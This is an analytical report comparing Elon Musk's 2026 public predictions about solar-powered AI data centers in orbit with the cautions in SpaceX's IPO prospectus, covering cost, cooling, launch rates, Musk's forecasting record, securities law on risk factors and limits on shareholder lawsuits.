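Musk made the best-known prediction about orbital computing two months before the date on SpaceX's confidential draft. On January 22, 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, he called solar-powered AI data centers in space a "no brainer" because space is so cold. pv magazine's *Musk at WEF* (2026) quotes the passage at length. He then said space would become the cheapest place to put AI "within two years, maybe three at the latest", according to Fortune (2026). News reports often combine these separate remarks about cooling and cost.

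Musk also mentioned a condition, full reusability, which he said would cut the cost of reaching space by a factor of 100, according to Business Today (2026). SpaceX aimed to achieve this in 2026, according to a summary of the talk by Stellar Moments. The Davos prediction therefore depended on the same requirement that SpaceX later put in its first risk factor.

### How the timetable moved

| Date (2026) | Setting | Claim |
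|---|---|---|
| January 22 | World Economic Forum, Davos | AI satellites within "a few years"; space cheapest for AI within two or three |
| February 2 | Statement on the xAI merger | Space cheapest "within 2 to 3 years"; a path to launching 1 terawatt a year |
| Early February | Interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel | 10,000 Starship launches a year with 20 to 30 ships |
| June 8 | SpaceX video released during the roadshow | The AI satellite is "much simpler than a Starlink satellite" |
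| July | Remarks on the schedule | First launches in 2027 |
| August 4 | Call with analysts | First launches "next year"; eventually well over 1 million metric tons a year to orbit |
| November 7 | Baron Investment Conference, New York | First launch in the third quarter of 2027; massive scale by 2029 |

The planned date of the first launch has moved earlier since June. The roadshow slides in SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026) give 2028 as the year AI satellites start flying on Starship. About a week after the roadshow began, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told CNBC that the company would probably launch full AI1 satellites "late next year". No Starship had flown in between, so a new test result cannot explain the earlier date. Musk also named 2027 in July, according to *SpaceX начнёт запускать дата-центры в космос уже в 2027 году* (Jin, 2026). He narrowed it to the third quarter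 in November, according to *Musk targets 3Q27 launch for Nvidia-powered space data centers* (Liang, 2026).

Ehsan (2026) argues in *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027* that the gap between Musk's 2027 date and the prospectus's 2028 date matters to shareholders. The gap matters less than it seems, because the two dates are only months apart and a few test satellites could fly in 2027 before SpaceX begins deploying a fleet in 2028. Musk's date for achieving low costs is much harder to reconcile with the prospectus.

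### Cheapest by January 2029

The three-year period in Musk's Davos remark ends in January 2029. If SpaceX began deploying AI satellites on the first day of 2028, it would have just over a year to make orbit the cheapest place for AI. A first launch in the third quarter of 2027 would give it three to six more months.

In the prospectus, SpaceX says it intends to begin earning money from the satellites by the end of the decade. That could be almost two years after Musk's deadline for achieving the lowest cost.

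The cost prediction can't come true unless the flight-rate prediction does first, because low cost depends on flying ships many times and building satellites in bulk. If SpaceX quadrupled its Starship flights every year from this year's four, it would make 64 in 2028. If all 64 carried AI satellites, they would deliver 0.64 gigawatts by SpaceX's planning figures. A year of daily flights, which Musk expects to begin by about August 2027, would deliver nearly six times as much.

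The November remark leaves even less time for scale to bring down costs. If "by 2029" means by the start of that year, SpaceX would reach massive scale and the lowest cost at the same time. If it means during the year, SpaceX would have to reach the lowest cost before reaching the scale that is supposed to make it possible.

Deutsche Bank did not expect the cost of orbital data centers to come close to that of ground ones until well into the 2030s, according to *Elon Musk’s bold new plan to put AI in orbit* (2026). Four months later, the bank helped sell SpaceX's shares.

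### The claims one by one

| Part of the claim | Musk | SpaceX's warning | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| First launch | Third quarter of 2027 | Deployment "as early as 2028" | Months apart; compatible if the first satellites are tests |
| Date of lowest cost | January 2029 at the latest | The business may never be viable | Very hard to reconcile |
| Launch | Full reusability cuts cost a hundredfold | A large fleet needs full reusability | Compatible |
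| Solar power | Five times better in space | Cheaper energy on Earth could shrink the advantage | Compatible |
| Cooling | "Very efficient" | None on removing heat continuously | No matching warning |
| Maintenance | No ongoing needs | A failed part can mean "permanent capacity loss" | Contradictory in substance |
| Scale | 100 gigawatts a year, later 1 terawatt | The timeline may be impossible to determine | Different confidence |
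| Certainty | "No brainer" | "May not achieve commercial viability" | Different confidence, by a wide margin |

**Launch cost.** It is unclear which launch cost Musk's hundredfold cut starts from. Cutting the historical average, which the roadshow slides use as the baseline for Starship's target, would bring the cost to $185 per kilogram. Cutting the slides' $2,700 figure for Falcon 9 would bring it to $27. Stellar Moments reports a figure of under $100 a pound, or $220 per kilogram. In August, Johnsen told analysts that Starship aims to make launch ten times cheaper than on Falcon 9, according to SpaceX's transcript. That would be $270 per kilogram if he meant the listed price per kilogram.

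In the earlier cost comparison, computing in orbit cost the same as in a new data center on grid power when launch cost about $85 per kilogram, or $170 if the satellites meet SpaceX's weight target. Only the $27 target is below both figures. If Starship only just met any of the other targets, computing in orbit could still cost more than on the ground.

**Solar power.** Musk and the prospectus agree that a solar cell produces five times as much energy in orbit as on the ground, and physics supports this. The wording in Business Today, "five times more efficient", is loose, because the cell converts about the same share of sunlight in both places but receives more light in orbit. SpaceX's warning is about the value of the extra energy, so both the warning and Musk's claim can be true.

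**Cooling.** At Davos, Musk argued that a radiator facing away from the Sun is exposed to a temperature of 3 kelvins, or −270°C. That figure is about right, but such extreme cold adds little cooling. A radiator at 60°C would still shed more than 99 percent as much heat if its surroundings were at 100 kelvins. An AI1 therefore needs a large radiator however cold space is. On Earth, evaporating about 220 liters of water an hour would remove as much heat as an AI1 has to shed.

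An investor who doubted Musk's account of cooling would have found no risk factor on the point.

In the merger statement, Musk wrote that the satellites would add capacity "with no ongoing operational or maintenance needs", according to Satellite Markets' *SpaceX Acquies xAI*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the weaker claim that overhead would be minimal. But technicians can't reach the satellites to repair them, so SpaceX would have to cover failures by launching spare processors and replacement satellites. It would also have to steer the fleet to avoid collisions.

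Shotwell made a similar remark in August, calling space "a pretty quiescent environment" while explaining why satellites keep working through natural disasters on the ground. In the prospectus, SpaceX calls space "harsh and unpredictable". Given the context of Shotwell's remark, the two descriptions conflict less than they appear to.

**Scale.** The prospectus repeats Musk's February figures of 100 kilowatts of computing per ton of satellites and 100 gigawatts of new computing a year, but adds that SpaceX may be unable to say when it will reach that scale. Musk went further on the August call, saying SpaceX would "probably ultimately" launch 10 million metric tons of satellites from Earth every year. That mass would provide one terawatt of computing and take 100,000 Starship flights carrying 100 tons each. The roadshow slides connect terawatts of new computing a year with factories on the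 Moon.

Musk described to Patel making 10,000 launches a year with 20 to 30 ships, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, each ship would have to fly every 18 to 26 hours. The only ship SpaceX has recovered had not flown again three weeks after its return.

Musk's figure for the mass SpaceX currently launches was also high. On the August call, he said the company delivers roughly 2,500 tons to orbit a year. Shotwell, who spoke next, said it delivered 1,041 tons in the first half of 2026, a rate of about 2,100 tons a year.

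**Certainty.** According to Fortune (2026), Musk wrote in the merger statement that AI in space was "obviously the only way to scale" in the long term. SpaceX warns that data centers on the ground could be enough. Both statements could be true, since the warning covers a future in which demand grows slowly, but "obviously" doesn't allow for that possibility. Musk has been more careful at other times. He introduced the February cost prediction as "my estimate" and told Patel what SpaceX would launch "if some of my predictions come true".

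In August, Musk also made building data centers on the ground sound easy, calling them "a trivial problem" compared with building large reusable rockets. If SpaceX can keep building on Earth that easily, it will need data centers in orbit later than the February statement implied.

### Optimism in SpaceX's own documents

Much of Musk's case also appears in SpaceX's documents for investors. SpaceX's *S-1* (2026) says the company believes its rockets and satellite factories can enable "cost-effective and rapid deployment" of AI satellites. SpaceX also claims in the prospectus to have solved the hardest part of developing them, and expects even 10 gigawatts a year to be an attractive business.

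The roadshow slides make stronger claims than the prospectus. One slide lists SpaceX's firsts, such as reaching orbit with a privately developed liquid-fuel rocket in 2008. The same slide calls SpaceX the only company "capable of building orbital AI compute at scale", although it had never run an AI processor in orbit. The slide on future milestones gives 2028 for the AI satellites without the words "as early as", which appear only in the small print near the front.

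Another slide describes catching and reflying the ship as "the remaining technical milestone" for Starship. Doing this once would complete that milestone but meet few of the conditions in the Starship risk factor.

Both Musk's public claims and SpaceX's filing express enthusiasm for orbital computing, but Musk also gave a date by which its cost would be low. SpaceX says only that it can "eventually" become cheaper than computing on the ground.

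### A goal or a prediction

Musk's defenders can point out that a founder sets a goal for engineers and investors to work toward, while a prospectus lists what could prevent the company from reaching it. Reuters called the filing "far more cautious" than Musk, but a list of dangers would be more cautious than almost any founder's speech. One expert told Scientific American that even if Musk missed his goal "by 50 percent or more", he would still have aimed beyond what anyone else can do.

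That is a good defense of Starship, because a late Starship would still outperform every other rocket. It is a weaker defense of a prediction about cost, because orbital data centers would compete with those on the ground, which already exist and do not depend on Starship. If Musk's three years became four and a half, the cost crossover would come in mid-2030. By then companies would have built much more capacity on Earth, and customers would have less need for data centers in orbit.

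Musk's financial position also offers a partial defense. He agreed not to sell any shares for 366 days after the IPO, so he could not sell in 2026 at a price his predictions had raised. The restriction ends in June 2027, shortly before the planned first launch. But the company itself sold shares in June 2026, at a price that depended on its prospects. Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* argues that only a history-making success could justify the valuation. Its headline goes too far, since a company can believe in a plan and still list the ways it might fail.

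The better criticism is that people heard that orbital data centers would be low-cost in "two to three years" without hearing most of the conditions. Musk did mention full reusability at Davos, but he left out that Starship must fly about daily, that the satellites must cost a small fraction of current estimates, and that electricity on Earth must not get much cheaper.

In the June 8 video, Musk argued that orbital data centers were not difficult to build, according to the Miami Herald. SpaceX set the price of its shares three days later. PitchBook's *Countdown to launch* (2026) called the video an unusual move during the quiet period, when US rules restrict what a company can say to promote its shares. Unlike the audience at Davos in January, investors who watched the video could also read the risk factors, which SpaceX had published by then.

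Since the listing, SpaceX has attached a warning to at least some of Musk's predictions. Its head of investor relations opened the August call by saying that actual results could differ materially and referring listeners to the risks in the company's filings. This general warning covered the whole call, but Musk did not repeat the specific conditions when he talked about the AI satellites.

Press coverage can make the claim even less clear. Griessel (2026), in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*, wrote that satellite-based computing may be here by 2027. A single AI1 would make that true, but it would have about one eleven-thousandth of the computing capacity that SpaceX had on the ground in September.

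### Musk's forecasting record

Musk has been making dated predictions about rockets and self-driving cars for more than a decade, so there is a record to check.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight of Falcon Heavy | 2011 | 2013 | February 2018 |
| Starship reaches orbit | September 2019 | Within six months | September 2026 |
| First cargo Starships land on Mars | 2017 | 2022 | Not yet |
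| SpaceX recovers a Starship upper stage | 2025 | 2026 | November 2026, on time |
| Starship can carry 100 metric tons to orbit | 2025 | 2026 | Not shown; about 44 tons so far |
| Starship flight 14 | August 4, 2026 | End of August | September 28 |
| A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | October 2016 | End of 2017 | Missed; an owner reported a supervised coast-to-coast trip at the end of 2025 |
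| More than a million Tesla robotaxis | April 2019 | 2020 | Missed; the first paid rides began in June 2025 with a handful of cars |

Musk's predictions about SpaceX have often come true late. In September 2019, he said he wanted Starship to reach orbit within six months, but it took exactly seven years. Falcon Heavy was about five years late, though its cost forecast has held up better than its date. SpaceX promised in 2011 that the rocket would carry cargo to orbit for about $1,000 a pound, or $2,200 per kilogram, and the roadshow slides now list $1,400 per kilogram. That figure assumes a full load, which no Falcon Heavy has carried.

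Some of Musk's recent forecasts have been closer. He was confident in 2025 that SpaceX would recover a ship in 2026, according to Wccftech, and it did so about six weeks before the year ended. Flight 14 was only four weeks late.

The most accurate forecasts were about single events. Musk has been much worse at predicting how quickly a new product would spread. In July 2025, he said that Tesla's robotaxis would probably be available to half the US population by the end of the year, but by then Tesla offered rides only in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. The launch of the first AI satellite is a single event, and a date in late 2027 or 2028 would fit his recent record. The forecast that orbit will become the cheapest place for AI depends on thousands of satellites and frequent flights, and he has missed forecasts of that kind by the most.

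Musk also tends to call a problem solved before the results are known. At Davos he called self-driving "essentially a solved problem", according to Stellar Moments. In August he said he considered Starship's heat shield "solved", although the ship from flight 13 was still floating in the ocean and SpaceX had not yet examined it up close. The next two ships survived re-entry, which partly supports his claim, but no ship has yet done so twice.

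SpaceX similarly cautions investors in its *S-1/A*, the June 3 amendment, that its rockets have needed "substantial time and resources" to fly often and cheaply enough to be viable. It warns that Starship may face "similar or greater challenges".

SpaceX planned to fly Falcon Heavy in a little over two years, but it took nearly seven, about three times as long. If the cost crossover also took three times as long as planned, it would come around January 2035, close to the dates that Bain and Deutsche Bank expect. One rocket is weak evidence for adjusting the forecast, and even the later date may be too optimistic, because Falcon Heavy only had to fly, while orbital computing has to become cheaper than data centers on the ground, which are also improving.

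## What a risk factor reveals about a company's beliefs

In an April headline on Futurism, Tangermann wrote that SpaceX had admitted AI data centers in space might be a terrible idea. Four months later, in *SpaceX Bets a Trillion-Dollar AI Story on Orbit*, Griffith (2026) wrote that the filing "admits the tech may not exist yet". A company admits something when it states a fact it knows and would rather keep quiet. A few of SpaceX's warnings fit that description, but most do not, because the law gives a company good reason to publish a warning even if its managers do not expect the harm.

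Griffith also overlooks that the heading about technologies "that do not exist" covers human augmentation and travel to Mars as well as orbital computing.

### Why companies warn about unlikely events

Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires a company to discuss the material factors that make buying its shares "speculative or risky", according to the text on FindLaw. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. When an event may never happen, US courts weigh its probability against the size of its effect, so an unlikely event can be material if it would do enough damage.

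The rule discourages warnings that could apply to any company. According to myctrl.tools' *17 CFR 229.105(b)*, a company must also explain how each risk affects it and, if the section is longer than 15 pages, summarize the main risks in no more than two pages. SpaceX's section is 38 pages long. But the company does not have to estimate how likely each risk is, and SpaceX gives no probability that orbital computing will fail.

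Section 11 of the Securities Act gives companies a financial reason to warn investors about risks. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, buyers can sue if any part of a registration statement misstated a material fact when it took effect, or left out a material fact that it needed. They can sue the company, its directors, everyone who signed the document and the banks that sold the shares. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't use that defense and can be liable even for an honest mistake.

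Damages are roughly the difference between the price an investor paid, up to the offering price, and the value of the shares when the investor sues. On August 4, SpaceX's shares closed $9.67 below the offering price. Across the 638,888,888 shares sold, that comes to $6.2 billion, although SpaceX could reduce the damages by proving that something else caused the fall. If leaving out a warning created even a 1 percent chance of losing a case that size, the expected cost would be $62 million, far more than the cost of adding a paragraph.

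Forecasts in an IPO need warnings even more than other forecasts do. In 1995, Congress created a safe harbor that protects companies from many private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong. The safe harbor, in Section 27A of the *Securities Act of 1933*, excludes forecasts made in connection with an IPO, so SpaceX could not rely on it for the prospectus or the roadshow slides. SpaceX can rely on it for forecasts made since the listing. To protect a spoken forecast, the company must say that actual results could differ materially and refer listeners to a written document that explains why. SpaceX's head of investor relations did so at the start of the August call.

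Courts may still protect a forecast in an IPO if specific warnings came with it. A 1993 case involved $675 million of bonds sold to finance Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. Investors sued over the prospectus's stated belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the same prospectus had warned in detail about the casino's size, its lack of an operating history and strong competition. The court also said that a vague, general disclaimer would not have been enough. SpaceX's warnings about reusability, chips and energy prices could similarly protect its stated belief that orbital computing will eventually be cheaper.

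In *Top 10 Practice Tips*, the lawyers Gelfond, Wechsler and Cohen call risk factors "a substantial mitigating factor" in lawsuits against a company. So even managers with complete confidence in orbital computing would list many ways it could fail. SpaceX also warns that earthquakes and hurricanes could damage its factories and launch sites, and readers don't take that as a prediction. It describes the harm from those disasters and from a Starship failure in almost the same words, so the wording doesn't show which it considers more likely.

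### When opinions and warnings mislead

SpaceX begins the Risk Factors by telling investors that the section reflects "our beliefs and opinions" about what could harm the company. The sentence is legal boilerplate, so it isn't direct evidence of what SpaceX's managers think. Calling a statement an opinion makes it harder to attack in court, and securities lawyers were circulating a nearly identical model paragraph by early March 2026, a few weeks before the date on SpaceX's confidential draft.

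The US Supreme Court set the limits of that protection in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later sued it over payments from drug makers. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead investors if the company does not hold it, if it contains a false statement of fact, or if the company omits facts about the opinion's basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

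SpaceX's belief that orbital computing can "eventually" cost less than computing on the ground is an opinion of this kind. If the company's engineers had concluded that it never could, and managers had published the belief without disclosing that conclusion, investors might have a claim. No public evidence suggests this happened. The word "eventually" also makes the belief very hard to prove wrong.

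A warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim against Google's parent company, Alphabet. After discovering a flaw in its social network, Google+, that exposed users' data, Alphabet had referred investors to its earlier, general warnings about data security. In 2023, the same court allowed a similar claim against Facebook, which had warned that others might misuse its users' data when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica already had. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question.

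SpaceX is careful to say that Starship delays "have in the past occurred", and by June 3 it had added flight 12, flown twelve days earlier, to its account of FAA investigations. It also says that it mentions past events only as examples, and that the risk factor section does not indicate whether any particular risk has already occurred. A court might not accept such a broad disclaimer if a specific warning misled investors. The question of past events hardly arises for the AI satellites, because SpaceX had not launched any.

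Leaving a subject out is riskier in a prospectus than in later reports. According to The D&O Diary, the Supreme Court held in 2024 that a company does not break the main rule against securities fraud merely by staying silent about something it had to disclose. But Section 11 does cover the omission of facts that the SEC's rules require. This could matter for cooling, which has no risk factor of its own. However, SpaceX describes the radiators elsewhere in the prospectus, and an investor would have to show that the missing warning was material.

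### Telling informative warnings from routine ones

A warning is evidence that managers are pessimistic only to the extent that pessimistic managers are more likely than optimistic ones to publish it. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that SpaceX's managers privately expect orbital computing to fail. If 99 percent of pessimistic managers and 95 percent of optimistic ones would publish a certain warning, reading it should raise the investor's estimate to only 51 percent (0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95)). If only half of the optimistic managers would publish it, the estimate should rise to 66 percent. These percentages are invented, but Section 11 pushes real companies toward the first case.

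Nobody can observe those percentages, but four questions about a warning's wording give a rough substitute. Is it specific to the company? Does it name a condition that the plan must meet? Does it state a fact that is already true? Could a rival copy it unchanged into its own prospectus? A yes to any of the first three makes the warning more informative, and a yes to the last makes it less so. The table applies these questions to four passages.

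| Passage | Specific to SpaceX? | Names a condition? | States a present fact? | Could a rival copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital computing and other initiatives "may not achieve commercial viability" | No | No | No | Yes |
| Orbital computing at scale needs far more AI chips than SpaceX can get | Partly | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| AI satellites at scale need full Starship reusability to be "economically compelling" | Yes | Yes | Partly; it is a judgment about costs | No |
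| SpaceX may launch its own payloads ahead of additional government contracts, partly to reach its orbital computing goals | Yes | No | No | No |

The passage about commercial viability, which newspapers quoted most, reveals the least about what SpaceX believes, because almost any company with an untested product could publish it. The text under that heading is more useful. There, SpaceX explains that cheaper energy on Earth or slower growth in AI could ruin the business.

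The passage about reusability is the most informative. SpaceX could have said only that Starship might be late, but it added a condition about reusability that matches the cost estimates. That reveals something about how SpaceX understands the economics. SpaceX was counting on achieving full reusability, so the passage does not show that the company expected to fail.

The last passage is evidence against the headline. SpaceX risked annoying the US government, one of its largest customers, by writing that its own payloads might come first. Managers who thought orbital computing was a terrible idea would have had little reason to take that risk. The evidence is not conclusive, since SpaceX also cites the cost of complying with government contracting rules.

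A passage can do well on these questions and still be wrong, as SpaceX was when it wrote that nobody else had operated AI computers in orbit.

### Warnings from other companies with unproven technology

Companies that depend on a single unproven technology often state more directly what they have not yet achieved. IonQ, an American maker of quantum computers, told investors when it went public in 2021 that it had not yet produced a scalable quantum computer. Oklo, which is developing small nuclear reactors and listed in 2024, disclosed that it had no binding contract to supply power to a customer. Investors could check both facts and see later whether they had changed.

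SpaceX was as direct as IonQ about the technology, writing that it had never operated orbital AI compute. It was less direct than Oklo about customers. It had no committed buyer for computing in orbit either, but before the share sale it removed its statement that the market did not exist. The comparison is a little unfair to SpaceX, which already earned billions from Starlink. IonQ and Oklo had no large established business, so their investors needed to know about such gaps more urgently.

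### What research has found about risk factors

Studies of thousands of US companies suggest that risk factors contain real information, despite the boilerplate. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (John Campbell and colleagues, 2014) examined annual reports from the first years after 2005, when the SEC began requiring them to include risk factors. Companies facing greater risks wrote more about risk and gave more space to the kinds they were most exposed to. The disclosures were also associated with share price volatility and company value, which suggests that investors used the information.

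Specific warnings appear to be more useful than general ones. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) counted how often companies mentioned names, places, dates and amounts in their risk factors. When a company was more specific, its share price moved more, in either direction, around the time it filed its annual report, and analysts were better at judging how risky it was. This supports giving more weight to the passage about Starship than to the one about viability.

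Changes in the wording of a company's reports can predict trouble. *Lazy Prices*, by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen (2020), compared US companies' quarterly and annual reports from 1995 to 2014 with their earlier ones. Companies that had changed the text substantially went on to have lower profits and more bankruptcies. An investor who bought shares in companies that changed little and bet against those that changed a lot would have earned up to 1.88 percent a month more than standard models of risk predict. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Prices barely reacted when the reports came out, which suggests that few investors had compared them with earlier ones.

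That finding is hard to apply to SpaceX's changes between March and June, because a listed company that rewrites an established report has usually had some news, while a company preparing an IPO revises its text for the SEC and its banks. In *Litigation Risk, Strategic Disclosure and the Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings*, Kathleen Hanley and Gerard Hoberg (2012) studied such revisions in US prospectuses from 1996 to 2005 and found that companies with stronger disclosure were less likely to face lawsuits of any kind. This suggests that a well-advised company would write more specific warnings about Starship and chips, as SpaceX did, whatever it believed about orbital computing.

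All these results are averages. An investor can learn from them that companies with more specific warnings tend to be easier to assess, but not how likely SpaceX's satellites are to be profitable.

### Investors and analysts since the listing

SpaceX's shares started trading on June 12, 23 days after the company published the warnings, so there was no immediate share price reaction to measure. Price movements since then also reflect ground computing, Starlink, capital spending and the wider market.

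Some analysts thought the shares were too expensive. *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Morningstar valued SpaceX at $780 billion on the day trading began, 44 percent of the $1.77 trillion implied by the IPO price. That valuation covered the whole company, so it does not show how much Morningstar discounted orbital computing.

After the first quarterly report, analysts focused on SpaceX's existing businesses. *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) reports that second-quarter revenue was 14.6 percent above the average forecast, and that analysts then sharply raised their forecasts for earnings and capital spending.

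The FCC's approval in November did not persuade every specialist. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects "a pilot fleet at most" because of limits on launch capacity, cooling and chip life. Canales used to work for Viasat, which opposed SpaceX's application, but SpaceX's own figures point to the same obstacles. Readers can check such arguments, so they are better evidence about the plan than SpaceX's warning that it may not be viable.

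### Lawsuits and the limits on them

No shareholder appears to have sued SpaceX over its claims about orbital computing by early December 2026. In its first quarterly report, SpaceX listed cases about content moderation, privacy and patents, and said it had set aside more than $350 million for probable legal costs, according to Swift (2026). A shareholder group, SOC Investment Group, did complain to the SEC in June that the IPO filing was incomplete because it omitted the departure of xAI's co-founders after the merger, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

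Two other cases suggest what a lawsuit against SpaceX might look like. Proskauer's *It's Not All Rocket Science* describes a suit that a shareholder filed against the rocket company Firefly Aerospace in November 2025, three months after its IPO. The shareholder alleges that Firefly overstated demand for its spacecraft and the commercial viability of its Alpha rocket. SpaceX could answer a similar claim by pointing to its warning that orbital computing may not be viable. Tesla shareholders who sued over robotaxis cite Musk's social media posts as well as the company's statements, according to Outlook Business' *Shareholders Sue Tesla, Musk Over Alleged Misleading Robotaxi Promises*. Musk's predictions about orbital computing could become evidence in the same way.

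SpaceX has made such cases harder to bring. Its bylaws ban class actions, in which one investor sues on behalf of many. Someone who bought 100 shares in the IPO was down $967 on August 4, far less than it would cost to sue alone. SpaceX was able to require arbitration because the SEC announced in September 2025 that mandatory arbitration clauses would no longer delay a company's registration, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026).

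The law professor Mohsen Manesh explains in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) that shareholders must take every dispute to the Texas Business Court, a state court, and that only cases it cannot hear go to arbitration. Only federal courts can hear fraud claims under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, so those claims would go to arbitration. Section 11 claims can stay in the Texas court, where Manesh considers the ban on class actions more open to challenge. IPO risk factors help to defend against Section 11 claims, so SpaceX still had reason to write protective warnings.

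If more than three similar claims go to arbitration within three years, the first proceeds and the others must wait, according to Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders*. Deminor finances investors' lawsuits, so it has a commercial interest in opposing these rules. Lawyers expect a court challenge, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits’ Orbit So Easily* (2026).

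The restrictions also make it harder to learn what SpaceX's managers believed. If a court case survives the early stages, investors can demand internal emails, forecasts and cost studies, and some of these usually become public, whereas arbitration is generally private. An internal cost study from before the IPO would be much better evidence of the managers' expectations than any risk factor.

Investors must bring Section 11 claims within three years of the offering, which means by June 2029. SpaceX expects to start earning money from its AI satellites by the end of the decade, so the deadline could pass before the business has succeeded or failed and anyone knows whether a claim is worth bringing.
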